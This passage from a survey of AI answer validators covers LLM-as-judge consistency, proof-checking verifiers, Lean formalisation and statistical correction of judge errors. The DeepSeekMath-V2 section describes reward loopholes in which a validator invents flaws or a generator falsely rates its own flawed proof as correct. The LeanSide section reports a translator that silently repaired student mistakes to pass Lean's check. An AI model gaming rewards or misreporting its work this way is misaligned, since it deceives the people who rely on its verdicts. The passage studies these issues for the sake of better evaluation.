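Even single verdicts are somewhat unstable. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had 13 models compare pairs of answers to 650 questions. Each model judged every pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and a consistent judge would prefer the same answer both times. When the answers came from six models of very different ability, Gemini 2.5 Pro was inconsistent on 7% of pairs and GPT-5-Chat on 14%. When one model had written all the answers, the rates rose to 25% and 44%. Comparing answers from the same model is harder, and it is what a validator does when it picks the best of a model's many attempts or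 scores them for training.

Panels of three different models were usually a little more consistent than their best member, but debates between copies of one model often reduced consistency. People were not very consistent either. When different graduate students judged a hard pair in opposite orders, their verdicts conflicted 33% of the time. Consistency is only a minimum requirement, since a judge can consistently prefer the wrong answer.

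### What human reviewers found

A validator's results on exam questions are only indirect evidence of how it will behave on unsolved ones. Direct evidence comes from having people check the answers it accepts. The o3 pipeline accepted 193 of 4,000 answers by eight models, and the accepted answers covered 144 questions. Experts and the users who had asked the questions examined 91 of those questions and found correct answers to 10.

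Of the reviewed questions, 11% had a correct accepted answer, well below the 31% precision the same pipeline had on the exam. But Nie and colleagues note that it is easier to prove an answer wrong than right, so the reviewed answers lean towards wrong ones. The share for all 144 questions could be anywhere from 7%, if none of the other 53 has a correct accepted answer, to 44%, if all of them do. This range includes the exam's 31%, so the review neither confirms nor refutes that figure.

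Invented references were a common failure. A user of MathOverflow, a site for research mathematics, asked how a technique from computability theory fits into topos theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. The model o3-pro answered confidently, citing a 1994 paper in the *Proceedings of the American Mathematical Society*, and the validator accepted the answer. The reviewer looked up the journal and found that the paper does not exist. The validator used models reasoning from memory, which are poorly suited to catching false citations. Searching the web would probably catch many such errors with little extra work.

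The validator also failed to follow its instructions. When a user asked whether a well-known search method is fast on a certain class of logic formulas, o3's answer opened with "Nobody knows" and explained why the question was open. The correctness prompt explicitly rules out such answers, but the validator passed this one.

In other cases, the validator was less clearly wrong. A user of the science fiction site wanted to identify a story about a man who wakes to find that society has collapsed. o3-pro named Wilson Tucker's novel *The Year of the Quiet Sun*. The reviewers marked the answer incorrect because some of its supporting details, including the book's length, were false. The user later accepted a person's answer that named the same book. A false positive on a long answer can therefore mean either that the conclusion is wrong or that only some of the details are wrong.

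Reviewers can also confirm wrong answers. One of the ten confirmed answers concerns a matrix of normally distributed random numbers whose rows have different scales. A standard procedure called QR decomposition turns the matrix's columns into perpendicular columns of length one, and the answer gives a formula for how likely each result is. The person who had asked the question thought the answer looked correct at first inspection, and a doctoral student in mathematics among the paper's authors judged it correct. But the formula is right only for a single column, not in general. For square matrices, it makes every result equally likely, whatever the scales. This is wrong because QR decomposition leaves the direction of the first column unchanged, apart from a possible change of sign, and unequal scales make some directions more likely than others.

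### Measuring the generator–validator gap

Nie and colleagues built their validators on the hypothesis that judging an answer to a hard question may be easier than producing one. Their main evidence is that o3 answered about 20% of the exam questions correctly but judged other models' answers with 65% accuracy. They also found that validation accuracy rose faster than answer accuracy as models got stronger.

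These two percentages are not comparable, because a guess at an open-ended question is almost always wrong, while a guess at a yes-or-no verdict is right half the time. If 20% of the answers are correct, rejecting all of them gives 80% accuracy, 15 points more than o3's. With 65% accuracy at this base rate, J could be anywhere from −0.19 to 0.56, so the accuracy doesn't show that the verdicts were better than chance.

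The error rates in the table are better evidence. With the plain prompt, J was 0.10 for o3-mini and 0.34 for o3, so the stronger model was better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers also tested their validators on 30 Stack Exchange questions with known answers and found a similar pattern of accuracy, which gives some support to using an exam as a surrogate. But 30 questions are too few to estimate error rates precisely.

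Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the gap in a way that avoids the problem. Let *f* be the generator, *g* the validator and U the average quality of a set of answers. Then

gap(*f*, *g*) = U(answers from *f* after filtering by *g*) − U(all answers from *f*).

If answers are simply right or wrong and the validator accepts or rejects them, the gap on a single question is precision minus the base rate. Writing *b* for the base rate and *a* for the share of answers accepted, this becomes

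gap = precision − *b* = *b*(1 − *b*) × J / *a*.

The gap is positive exactly when J is positive. A validator that accepts everything has a gap of zero, and one that rejects everything leaves no answers to measure. For all 500 exam answers together, the formula gives 27 percentage points for the two-model pipeline and 0.3 for the plain prompt to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Song and colleagues calculate the gap for each question separately and then average the results. This matters because a validator can raise its overall precision just by accepting more answers to easy questions, even if it can't tell a good answer from a bad one on any particular question. The UQ figures can't be used to distinguish recognizing easy questions from recognizing good answers, because each exam question had only one answer.

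In one set of experiments, models wrote 128 answers to each of several thousand mathematics questions and then judged those answers. The smallest models gained nothing from filtering their answers by these judgments, even though some of the answers were correct. Among larger models, the relative gap, which is the gain from filtering divided by the room left for improvement, grew steadily with the computing power used in pre-training, but only for some ways of asking for a verdict.

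When one model judged another's answers, the gap was larger for stronger validators and smaller for stronger generators. A strong generator leaves less room for improvement, and its remaining mistakes tend to be subtle. Developers therefore can't assume that a validator they tested on one generator will work as well on its successor.

### Recognising a fact before being able to recall it

For simple facts, researchers can trace the gap between confirming a fact and producing it back to training data. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on sentences stating 150 invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease, and tested each model throughout training. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it, and the gap usually closed with more training. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the models' ability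 to produce the original ones collapsed quickly, while their ability to confirm them declined more slowly.

Davidson and colleagues correct for the problem that affects UQ's comparison. They subtract from a model's accuracy the score it would get by always giving the more common verdict:

corrected score = accuracy − max(share of correct candidates, share of wrong candidates).

By this measure, o3's 65% becomes −15 points and the two-model pipeline's 85.4% becomes −1.6 points. A negative score means that someone who minds both kinds of error equally would have done better to reject everything. The verdicts can still contain information, as the pipeline's did, with a J of 0.19.

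The researchers could not control the training data of commercial models, so they used facts that vary in how often people write about them. They asked models from the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 families for share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither produce nor confirm the least documented facts. They could confirm more of the somewhat better documented facts than they could produce, and they could do both for the best documented ones.

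Basketball games from around 2013 fall in the middle. GPT 5.4 gave the correct score for 50% of them, but when checking a score, it accepted correct ones 80% of the time and rejected altered ones 88% of the time. Its J was 0.68, far higher than any validator achieved on Humanity's Last Exam. More reasoning did not meaningfully improve the overall result.

The comparison makes the model look somewhat better than it should, because the wrong scores came from the researchers and not from a model's own mistakes. Wrong candidates that resemble a fact from the training data are harder to reject. When the researchers asked about weekly music charts, models were more likely to accept a wrong song if it had held the same position a week earlier or later. Similarly, in the experiments with invented facts, after the researchers changed a fact and trained the models on the new version, the models gave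 the new answer when asked but accepted both the old and new answers as correct.

This kind of gap is unlikely to help much with an open mathematics problem, because no training text contains the solution. It could help identify a forgotten novel, if the training text covers the book well enough for the model to recognise the plot but not well enough for it to produce the title unaided.

### Validators since 2025

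In June 2026, UQ's website still listed ten solved questions, the same number as in September 2025. The lack of change reflects the limited supply of reviewers more than the abilities of AI, since people had yet to check many of the accepted answers and the site covered nine models, none of them released in 2026.

Other projects show that AI can now solve some questions of this type. Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia writes proofs in ordinary language, checks them and revises them. It went through 700 Erdős problems that a public database listed as open, and human experts evaluated the results. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that 13 of the problems had solutions, five apparently new and eight already in the literature. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) credits Aletheia with solving four of the problems. After experts accept a proof, someone still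 has to find out whether it is new.

Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested validators more directly in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*. They collected 70 research-level mathematics problems from university faculty. For each, they selected nine solutions written by language models, four correct and five wrong, and read every derivation. A validator then scored the solutions from 1 to 10 without seeing the correct answer. With OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B as validator, the top-scoring solution was correct for 67% of the problems, compared with 44% expected from a random choice. A correct solution scored higher than a wrong one in about 71% of comparisons.

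They got better results by asking the model to use a solution instead of judging it. The model receives a candidate solution as a worked example and then tries to solve closely related problems with known answers. If the candidate contains the right method, the model should do better on them. The candidate's score is the average success rate:

utility(*C*) = average share of related problems solved after reading *C*.

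With GPT-OSS-120B, this method raised the share of correct top choices from 67% to 76% and the share of correct comparisons from 71% to 80%. The researchers found that an authoritative style had less effect on its judgments and that it was better at marking down solutions with faulty reasoning. It could also distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones on problems the model could rarely solve itself.

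Someone has to write the related problems with known answers that the method needs. Son and colleagues paid the faculty members about $600 for each problem together with its variants and solutions. Suitable variants may not exist for a question that nobody has solved. A wrong solution can also contain a useful method, and it would then get a high score.

These validators were open-weight models from 2025, so stronger models may well do better. Some benchmark designers avoid the need for such validators. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) presents 113 problems in mathematics and physics, most of them unsolved, chosen so that a program can check any proposed answer. This requirement excludes the history questions, the questions about forgotten novels and most of the proofs in UQ, but it means the verdicts don't depend on a language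 model.

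## Validators trained to check mathematical proofs

A correct final answer is weak evidence that the reasoning behind it is sound. Someone who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is right, but the same method turns 36/64 into 3/4, which is wrong. A program that compares answers with a key would give the 1/4 full marks. It also can't grade the many problems that ask for a proof, which have no final answer to compare.

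Training a model to find answers does not seem to teach it to judge arguments. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B with rewards for correct final answers, and its success rate on problems with a final answer rose from 30.0% to 47.5%. When asked to label each step of 200 proofs as correct or incorrect, the trained model labelled every step correctly in 48.3% of the proofs, compared with 48.2% before the training.

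Fixed rules can't check prose proofs because these proofs leave so much out. According to *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), formal proofs are easy to check because each step has one exact meaning and the proof consists of separate units with stated premises and conclusions. A mathematician writing in prose for colleagues skips routine steps, relies on the conventions of the field and may use an assumption from ten pages earlier. The reader has to fill these gaps to find out whether they are harmless.

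### Learning from experts' scores

DeepSeek-AI trained a validator for prose proofs as part of its model DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe the method. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them:

- **1:** the proof is complete and justifies every step.
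- **0.5:** the overall logic is sound, but there are minor errors or missing details.
- **0:** the proof has a fatal error or a critical gap.

The validator reads the problem and the proof but no reference solution. It writes a critique that lists any flaws and then predicts the experts' score. Its reward in reinforcement learning is

reward = 1 − |predicted score − expert score|.

If the experts scored a proof 0, a prediction of 0 earns 1, 0.5 earns 0.5, and 1 earns 0.

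This formula has a loophole because it ignores the critique. Suppose a proof fails because it divides by a quantity that could be zero. The validator can object to a different, correct step and still earn the full reward by predicting a score of 0. Anyone who used that critique to repair the proof would change the correct step and leave the error in place.

The researchers closed the loophole with a second model, the meta-verifier, which reviews critiques. Experts scored a set of critiques according to whether the reported flaws existed and justified the predicted score, and the meta-verifier learned to predict these scores. The validator's reward then became

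reward = (1 − |predicted score − expert score|) × critique quality,

so an invented flaw can now cost the validator its whole reward even when the predicted score is right. On proofs held back from training, average critique quality rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the predicted scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier assigned these quality ratings, and the validator had just been through training that rewarded high ratings from it. Some of the rise could therefore reflect the meta-verifier's own mistakes. Ratings from experts would be stronger evidence.

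The validator's scores then served as rewards for a generator. Shao and colleagues noticed that a generator asked to write and assess a proof in one go tended to call it correct, even when the validator easily found flaws. They therefore made the generator add a critique and a score of its own, and rewarded both parts:

reward = 0.76 × validator's score for the proof + 0.24 × quality of the self-assessment.

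A failed proof that the generator presents as correct receives a reward of 0. The same proof receives 0.24 if the generator accurately describes its faults, and a correct proof receives 1 if the generator recognises it as correct. This rewards honesty only about flaws that the validator detects. If the validator wrongly gives a flawed proof a score of 1, the generator can receive the full reward by also scoring the proof 1, but receives only 0.76 if it scores the proof 0.

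### Labels without experts

As the generator improved, its mistakes became subtler and experts needed more time to find them. The researchers replaced the experts with a procedure that labels new proofs automatically:

1. The validator writes several independent critiques of a proof.
2. The meta-verifier reviews each critique that reports a flaw several times. The critique counts as confirmed if most of the reviews agree with it.
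3. If enough confirmed critiques give the lowest score that any critique gave, the proof receives that score.
4. If no critique contains a confirmed flaw, the proof receives a 1.
5. The researchers discard any other proof or send it to experts.

This procedure supplied all the labels in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but don't give the rate of agreement.

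The procedure relies on the observations that confirming a flaw someone has pointed out is easier than finding it, and that repeated attempts are more likely to find it. If each critique had an independent 10% chance of catching a certain flaw, 64 critiques would all miss it only about once in 850 cases. But repeated attempts by one model tend to miss the same flaws, so all 64 may miss this one. The flawed proof then receives a 1, and the next version of the validator is trained on that label.

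### Who graded the results

For its hardest tests, the system started with 64 proofs of each problem and wrote 64 critiques of each proof. It revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, or until one passed all 64 checks. The same model wrote and judged the proofs, and mathematicians then graded the highest-scoring ones. In other tests, the system's own validator graded the proofs.

| Test | Problems | Graded by | Result |
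|---|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 6 | Experts | 5 solved |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 6 | Experts | 4 solved, partial credit for another |
| Putnam 2024 (North American undergraduates) | 12 | Experts | 11 solved, 118 of 120 points |
| IMO-ProofBench | 60 | Experts | Ahead of Google DeepMind's olympiad system on the easier half |
| Problems at the level of China's high-school league | 91 | Its own validator | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects |
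| Problems proposed for IMO 2024 | 31 | Its own validator | Scores rose as the model revised its proofs |

The best human score on the Putnam was 90. The expert-graded results are the stronger evidence, because experts could still deduct points for a flaw that the validator missed.

When the same validator grades the test, a flaw it misses in training goes unnoticed in testing too. The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is also uneven, because only DeepSeek's generator had learned from this validator's scores. For example, the scoring rules deny full marks to a proof that cites a published result without proving it, and DeepSeek's generator had trained under this rule. Its lead may therefore partly reflect familiarity with this validator's standards.

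The expert grades also give some evidence about the validator. The contest problems that experts marked as fully solved had passed all 64 checks, and for most of the others the model had found real faults in its own proofs. But the three contests had only 24 problems, all written for school pupils or undergraduates. The grades reflect the generator and validator together, so they don't give the validator's error rates.

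### Splitting a proof into modules

Another approach is to change the proof instead of the validator. Barkallah and colleagues rewrite a proof in a form they call Pseudo-Formalization, which has the structure of a formal proof but uses ordinary language. A general language model does all the work, without further training:

1. It divides the proof into modules, each with its premises, its conclusion and the argument between them. Modules can use one another's conclusions, but not in a circle.
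2. It checks each module separately, assuming that the conclusions it relies on are correct.
3. It goes through the reported errors and decides which ones matter, at a level of strictness the user chooses.
4. It can repeat the process several times and accept the proof only if every run does.

For example, a model's solution to a 2024 IMO problem first showed that a certain set can't contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma used this result as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but not the second. The rewriting put the exact earlier result next to the argument that misused it, and the model detected the mismatch.

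The researchers measured how many errors this method finds and how many of its objections are justified. Their hardest test used 16 proofs from the second round of First Proof, in which referees had described 24 errors. A single run with GPT-5.5 found 66% of the errors, and 77% of its objections matched a referee's. When the same model read the original prose, it found 54% of the errors, and 76% of its objections matched. The difference is about three errors. GPT-5.5 also decided which objections matched.

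The method did worse on published papers. The researchers collected 100 papers whose authors had later corrected mistakes, with 109 known errors among them. Even after eight runs with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, the method missed roughly 40% of these errors. It also raised several objections per paper that matched no known error, some of which may be real mistakes that the authors never reported. On 200 AI-written solutions to competition problems, it found about 90% of the wrong steps. Plain prompting found about as many but wrongly flagged more correct steps.

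Rewriting a proof can add an error or repair one that was in the original. To limit this, the model can compare the new version with the original and correct any differences. Even when the model judged the rewritten competition proofs in one go, without checking the modules separately, it did better than with the original text.

### Strict checking of every step

In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Sun (2026) asks the model to expand each step in more detail instead of looking for flaws directly. The model lists the facts each step uses, separating those from the proof, those from other literature and those that are routine. It may mark a step as verified only if it supports every outside fact with a proof or a precise source. To mark a step as flawed, it must identify a specific false statement or invalid inference and confirm the error on a second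 look. It accepts a proof only when it has verified every step, and rejects the proof after five attempts in a row without progress.

Sun tested this on 21 research-level proofs from First Proof, 11 valid and 10 flawed. The table shows averages over three trials and Youden's index (J) calculated from those averages.

| Method | Valid proofs rejected (of 11) | Flawed proofs accepted (of 10) | J |
|---|---|---|---|
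| GPT-5.4, whole proof at once | 2.67 | 2.33 | 0.52 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof at once | 3.67 | 2 | 0.47 |
| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 2 | 1 | 0.72 |
| Codex 5.4, strict step-level checking | 3 | 0 | 0.73 |

The strict method rejected all ten flawed proofs, but a method that accepts 26% of flawed proofs would have about a one-in-twenty chance of doing the same. Reading one sentence at a time, without the record-keeping, gave the same total of 18 correct verdicts, so most of the benefit may come from reading the proof in small pieces.

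The three valid proofs that the strict method rejected relied on unstated conventions. Two of them divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix described as positive semi-definite. Such a matrix can have zeros on its diagonal, so the validator's objection was correct under the definition. Experts accepted the proofs because the matrices used in this field normally have positive diagonals.

These proofs, and experts' comments on them, were already public. Sun discarded any run whose records showed that the model had come across this material. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly after a simple request to find flaws or gaps. Sun suspects this was because its training data included discussions of the proofs. The other models may have had a similar advantage.

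Checking in small steps seems to help with some errors much more than others. In *Theoria*, Saldivar and Slivinski (2026) rewrite a solution as a series of states, each listing what the solution has established so far. Every change from one state to the next needs a justification, which can be a citation, a computation or a fact given in the problem. A hidden assumption that readers could miss in prose then appears as a change without a justification. They planted one error in each of 95 solutions and had GPT-5.5 look for it. Checking step by step caught 94.7% of the errors, while judging the solution as a whole caught 83.2%. For hidden assumptions the figures were 91% and 63%, but the two methods did equally well on wrong arithmetic and misapplied theorems.

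Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. When Saldivar and Slivinski applied step-by-step checking to a model's own answers to 185 expert-level questions, it accepted 105, of which 96 matched the answer key. Taking the 105 answers with the highest model confidence worked just as well, with 97 or 98 matches depending on the model. But the methods often made different mistakes. Of the answers accepted by both step-by-step checking and one of the confidence rankings, 95% to 96% were correct.

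### Using Lean to label prose

A validator that judges individual steps can also learn from labelled examples, but labels are expensive. PRM800K, a collection of mathematical solutions labelled by people, contains about 800,000 labels. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues obtained labels from Lean instead. A Claude model wrote each proof in numbered steps, pairing every sentence with Lean code meant to express it. The model did not see Lean's output, so it could not use it to correct its mistakes.

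Lean then checked the code. Steps before the first failure were labelled "correct", and the failed step and all later steps were labelled "incorrect". Because Lean can reject sound mathematics over a detail of the code, a second model classified each failure by whether it came from the mathematics or the code. This produced 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 labelled steps, and the validator trained on them reads only the prose.

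Matching Lean code to prose introduces errors into the labels. In an early audit, Claude Opus 5 disputed only one of 52 proofs labelled correct but found no error in 20 of 47 labelled incorrect. The researchers then removed the kinds of failure that mostly came from the code. In each of the two largest remaining categories, Claude Opus 5 still judged 13 of 30 steps labelled wrong to be sound. A validator trained on these labels may learn to reject some correct reasoning.

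Training still raised the share of test proofs in which Qwen3-4B labelled every step correctly, from 48.2% to 74.7%. The same amount of training on PRM800K raised it to 60.3%. These test proofs came from the same process as the training data, so results on other tests matter more. On olympiad proofs graded by people, J rose from about 0.08 to 0.33. Training on PRM800K raised it only to 0.14, but led to better results on a test of short solutions like those in PRM800K. Claude Fable 5.1, a leading general model with no special training for the task, reached about 0.71 on the olympiad proofs. The small validator is cheaper to run, but its verdicts are still much less reliable.

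### Full formalisation in Lean

A more reliable solution is to translate the entire proof into Lean. Until recently this took too much work for most research. Lance Fortnow recounts in the Computational Complexity blog post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) that earlier Lean projects needed teams of volunteers to fill in the details.

Much of the work in writing a formal proof goes into facts that nobody would normally write down. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow gives an example from a short proof about randomised computation. The proof combines many fast calculations and needs the combined calculation to be fast too. This is so obvious that Fortnow did not mention it when explaining the proof in January 2025. A formal version has to prove it for a Turing machine, a simple theoretical model of a computer, which is very complicated. Before the post went online,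 OpenAI released a Lean proof of a major result in the same area, and Fortnow added that readers could perhaps ignore the whole post.

In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published AI-written proofs, both checked in Lean, of a central result in the theory of computation, VP ≠ VNP. It concerns two formulas that take a square grid of numbers. For a two-by-two grid with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger grids, both are sums of a huge number of products. The determinant has a shortcut that keeps the number of additions and multiplications below a fixed power of the grid's size *n*. As Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains, Anthropic's paper proves that the permanent has no such shortcut. It needs at least

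2^(*c* × (log *n*)^(4/3))

operations for some positive constant *c*. Any fixed power *n*^*k* equals 2^(*k* × log *n*), with logarithms to base 2. Since (log *n*)^(4/3) grows faster than log *n*, the number of operations eventually exceeds every fixed power.

Anthropic's paper is 70 pages long and comes with 73,000 lines of Lean, while OpenAI's proof has about 440,000 lines, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026). No mathematician had checked either proof in full when they came out. A few years earlier, checking a 70-page proof would have depended on expert readers or a fallible validator. Because AI could also translate the proof into Lean, a program could check every step on the day of publication. A family of problems without an easy automatic check can gain one this way, as long as models can express the mathematics in Lean.

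The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, went further. The mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, found it with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. There was no paper for people to read, as Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes. A day later, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four criteria that it met:

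1. Experts had examined the formal statement of the hypothesis.
2. The code compiled without errors, and dozens of people reproduced this.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem proved was exactly that statement.
4. Several separately written programs accepted the proof.

Sutherland (2026) also confirmed in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. This matters because a Lean file can declare new axioms, and without this check, a proof that assumed its conclusion would pass. Computers can do all of these checks except the first.

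### Whether the formal statement is the right one

As with other Lean proofs, people still had to confirm that the formal statement meant what it should. The statement here was already in Mathlib, and they had to examine only a few lines instead of 17 million. A new theorem may need many new definitions, any of which can contain a mistake.

Some mistakes make a formal statement false. The Riemann hypothesis is that certain zeros of a function, the points where it equals zero, all lie on one line. The function also has zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, so a formal version that didn't exclude them would be false. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* gives a similar example from the related statements in Alpöge's release, where replacing "greater than zero" with "at least zero" in one condition would include a column of zeros on another line. People tend to notice mistakes like these because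 nobody can prove the faulty statement.

A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of it. In VP ≠ VNP, a calculation may use an intermediate result any number of times. If the formal definition allowed each result to be used only once, the calculations would be more limited and the theorem would be weaker. It could still be named VP ≠ VNP and pass every check. An assumption that can never hold is even worse, because any conclusion follows from it.

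Models that translate prose into Lean sometimes change the meaning of both correct and incorrect steps. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a classroom study of a system that translates undergraduates' linear algebra proofs and reports the results of Lean's check. Experts reviewed 137 proofs and found that the system had changed the meaning of 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. The system most often changed an incorrect step by repairing the student's mistake. If a student forgot to transpose a matrix, for example, the dimensions no longer matched and Lean could not express the step. The system kept revising the code until Lean accepted it, which replaced the step with one the student had not written.

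LeanSide also translates each formal step back into ordinary language so that students can compare it with what they meant. The students noticed 83% of the unfaithful translations that the experts had identified.

The system also reported errors in 11 of the 56 fully correct proofs and called another four incomplete. In many of these cases, it failed to find a formal proof of a valid step. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026), which uses Lean to decide which answers earn a reward in training, therefore treats a failed check as inconclusive.

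When translating a proof into Lean silently repairs a mistake, how much that matters depends on the purpose of the check. Someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true can ignore the repair, because a repaired proof of the right statement is still a proof. But the repair matters to a teacher grading a student's argument, or to a developer who rewards a generator for its prose proofs. In the developer's case, Lean correctly accepts the repaired version, and the generator is rewarded for the flawed original.

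## How a validator's errors distort scores and the choice of the best answer

Nobody can translate a dietary plan or an answer about medieval roads into Lean, so people rely on fallible validators to check them. If they know how often a validator errs, they can work out how far to trust its verdicts and sometimes correct for its mistakes. Below, *p* is the base rate, *t* is the true-positive rate and *f* is the false-positive rate, so J = *t* − *f*.

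### The same validator on harder problems

On Humanity's Last Exam, the two-model pipeline that Nie and colleagues tested had a true-positive rate of about 0.246 and a false-positive rate of about 0.055. The table shows how it would judge 1,000 answers at three base rates if its true-positive and false-positive rates stayed the same.

| Base rate | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Precision |
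|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5 of 20 | 54 of 980 | 8% |
| 13% | 32 of 130 | 48 of 870 | 40% |
| 50% | 123 of 500 | 28 of 500 | 82% |

When only 2% of answers are correct, there are 49 wrong answers that a validator could mistakenly accept for every correct one. The same validator is therefore least reliable on the hardest problems, where correct answers are rarest.

The calculation is simpler with odds:

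odds after validation = odds before validation × *t* / *f*.

For this pipeline, *t* / *f* is about 4.5, so acceptance raises the odds that an answer is correct from 1:49 to about 1:11. Reaching 90% precision at that base rate would require a *t* / *f* of 441. If the pipeline still accepted a quarter of the correct answers, it could accept only about one wrong answer in 1,800. Researchers would need a very large test to confirm such a low rate. Even if the pipeline had accepted none of the 435 wrong exam answers, its false-positive rate could plausibly have been as high as 0.7%.

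On hard problems, it can therefore be worth rejecting many correct answers to keep the false-positive rate low. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which the scoring model AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. If 2% of all answers were correct, these rates would mean that 38% of the accepted answers were correct. However, the wrong answers in that test were artificially corrupted, and a model's natural mistakes may be harder to detect.

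### Correcting a reported score

When a developer tests a model, the base rate is the unknown quantity, because it is the model's true accuracy. The validator accepts correct answers at the rate *t* and wrong ones at the rate *f*, so

acceptance rate = *t* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*) = *f* + J × *p*.

Solving for *p* gives

true accuracy = (acceptance rate − *f*) / J.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening, and Lee and colleagues apply it to language models. Suppose a validator accepts 60% of a model's answers, with a false-positive rate of 0.3 and a true-positive rate of 0.9. J is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and the true accuracy is (0.6 − 0.3) / 0.6 = 50%. A developer who reported the acceptance rate as the model's accuracy would overstate it by ten percentage points.

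With these error rates, the acceptance rate overstates a model's accuracy when the true figure is below 75% and understates it when the true figure is above 75%. At 75%, the two kinds of mistake cancel out. The validator also makes differences between models look smaller. If a new model is right 60% of the time, the validator accepts 66% of its answers, so a ten-point improvement looks like six points.

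To use the formula, the developer has to estimate *t* and *f* from a calibration sample. People label some answers as correct or wrong, the validator judges the same answers without seeing the labels, and the developer counts how often it accepts each kind. These estimates are uncertain, and so is the acceptance rate. Lee and colleagues combine all three sources of uncertainty. If *A* is the acceptance rate among *n* test answers, and the calibration sample has *m*₁ correct answers and *m*₀ wrong ones, the standard error of the corrected score is approximately

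√[*A*(1 − *A*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² × *f*(1 − *f*)/*m*₀ + *p*² × *t*(1 − *t*)/*m*₁] / J.

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the corrected score. The published version also adjusts slightly for small samples.

In the example above, 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration labels, half of them for correct answers, give a corrected score of 50% plus or minus 10 points. Even an unlimited number of validator verdicts would only narrow the interval to plus or minus 9 points, because the developer would still have to estimate *t* and *f* from the same 200 labels.

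Uncertainty grows as J shrinks because the formula divides every error by J. With the error rates of the two-model UQ pipeline, J is only 0.19, and the same numbers of answers and labels would give an interval of plus or minus 28 points. If J is zero, the validator accepts the same share of answers no matter how good the model is, so no correction is possible.

In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. Their validator has the same error rates but accepts only 30% of the answers, so the corrected score is zero and the interval can only extend upward. But for the model with 50% accuracy, an interval of plus or minus 5 points requires about 640 labels, even with unlimited verdicts from the validator.

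A developer can reduce the number of labels needed by choosing whether to label more correct or more wrong answers. Lee and colleagues start with a pilot of about ten of each, roughly estimate the validator's error rates, and then decide how to divide the remaining labels. If a model is right only 10% of the time, the validator's mistakes on wrong answers cause most of the uncertainty. With the error rates in the example, the best division uses about 93% of the labels on wrong answers and needs roughly 40% fewer labels than an even split.

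With few labels, the estimates of *t* and *f* can also be far from the truth by chance. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates both rates and the model's score together, by finding the combination that makes the observed labels and verdicts most likely. The method considers only values of *t* and *f* inside 75% credible intervals computed from the calibration sample. Each rate has a 75% probability of lying inside its interval, given the labels and a neutral starting assumption. If the validator accepts 18 of 20 correct answers, for example, the method allows true-positive rates between about 78% and 94%. If it accepts 180 of 200, the range narrows to about 87% to 92%.

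The true rate will sometimes lie outside these limits, which biases the corrected score, but the limits also make the score vary less from one sample to another. In the researchers' tests, using the limits reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all answers alike. Estimating the rates separately for answers that the validator judged with high and low confidence reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The benefit was largest with few labels.

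### When the calibration problems differ

The correction still works if the calibration problems are easier than the target problems, as long as *t* and *f* are the same on both. The base rates can differ because the developer measures *t* only on correct answers and *f* only on wrong ones.

Another popular method, prediction-powered inference, is more sensitive to the base rate. In its basic form, it measures the average difference between verdicts and labels on the calibration sample and subtracts it from the acceptance rate. Suppose half of the calibration answers are correct, and the validator again has a *t* of 0.9 and an *f* of 0.3. It accepts 60% of the answers, 10 points too many, so the method subtracts 10 points from later acceptance rates. On harder problems, where a model is right only 10% of the time, the validator accepts 36% of its answers. Subtracting 10 points gives 26%,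 while the formula with *t* and *f* gives the correct 10%.

Neither method works if the error rates change. If the false-positive rate on the harder problems is 0.4 instead of 0.3, the validator accepts 45% of the answers, and the formula gives an accuracy of 25% instead of the true 10%.

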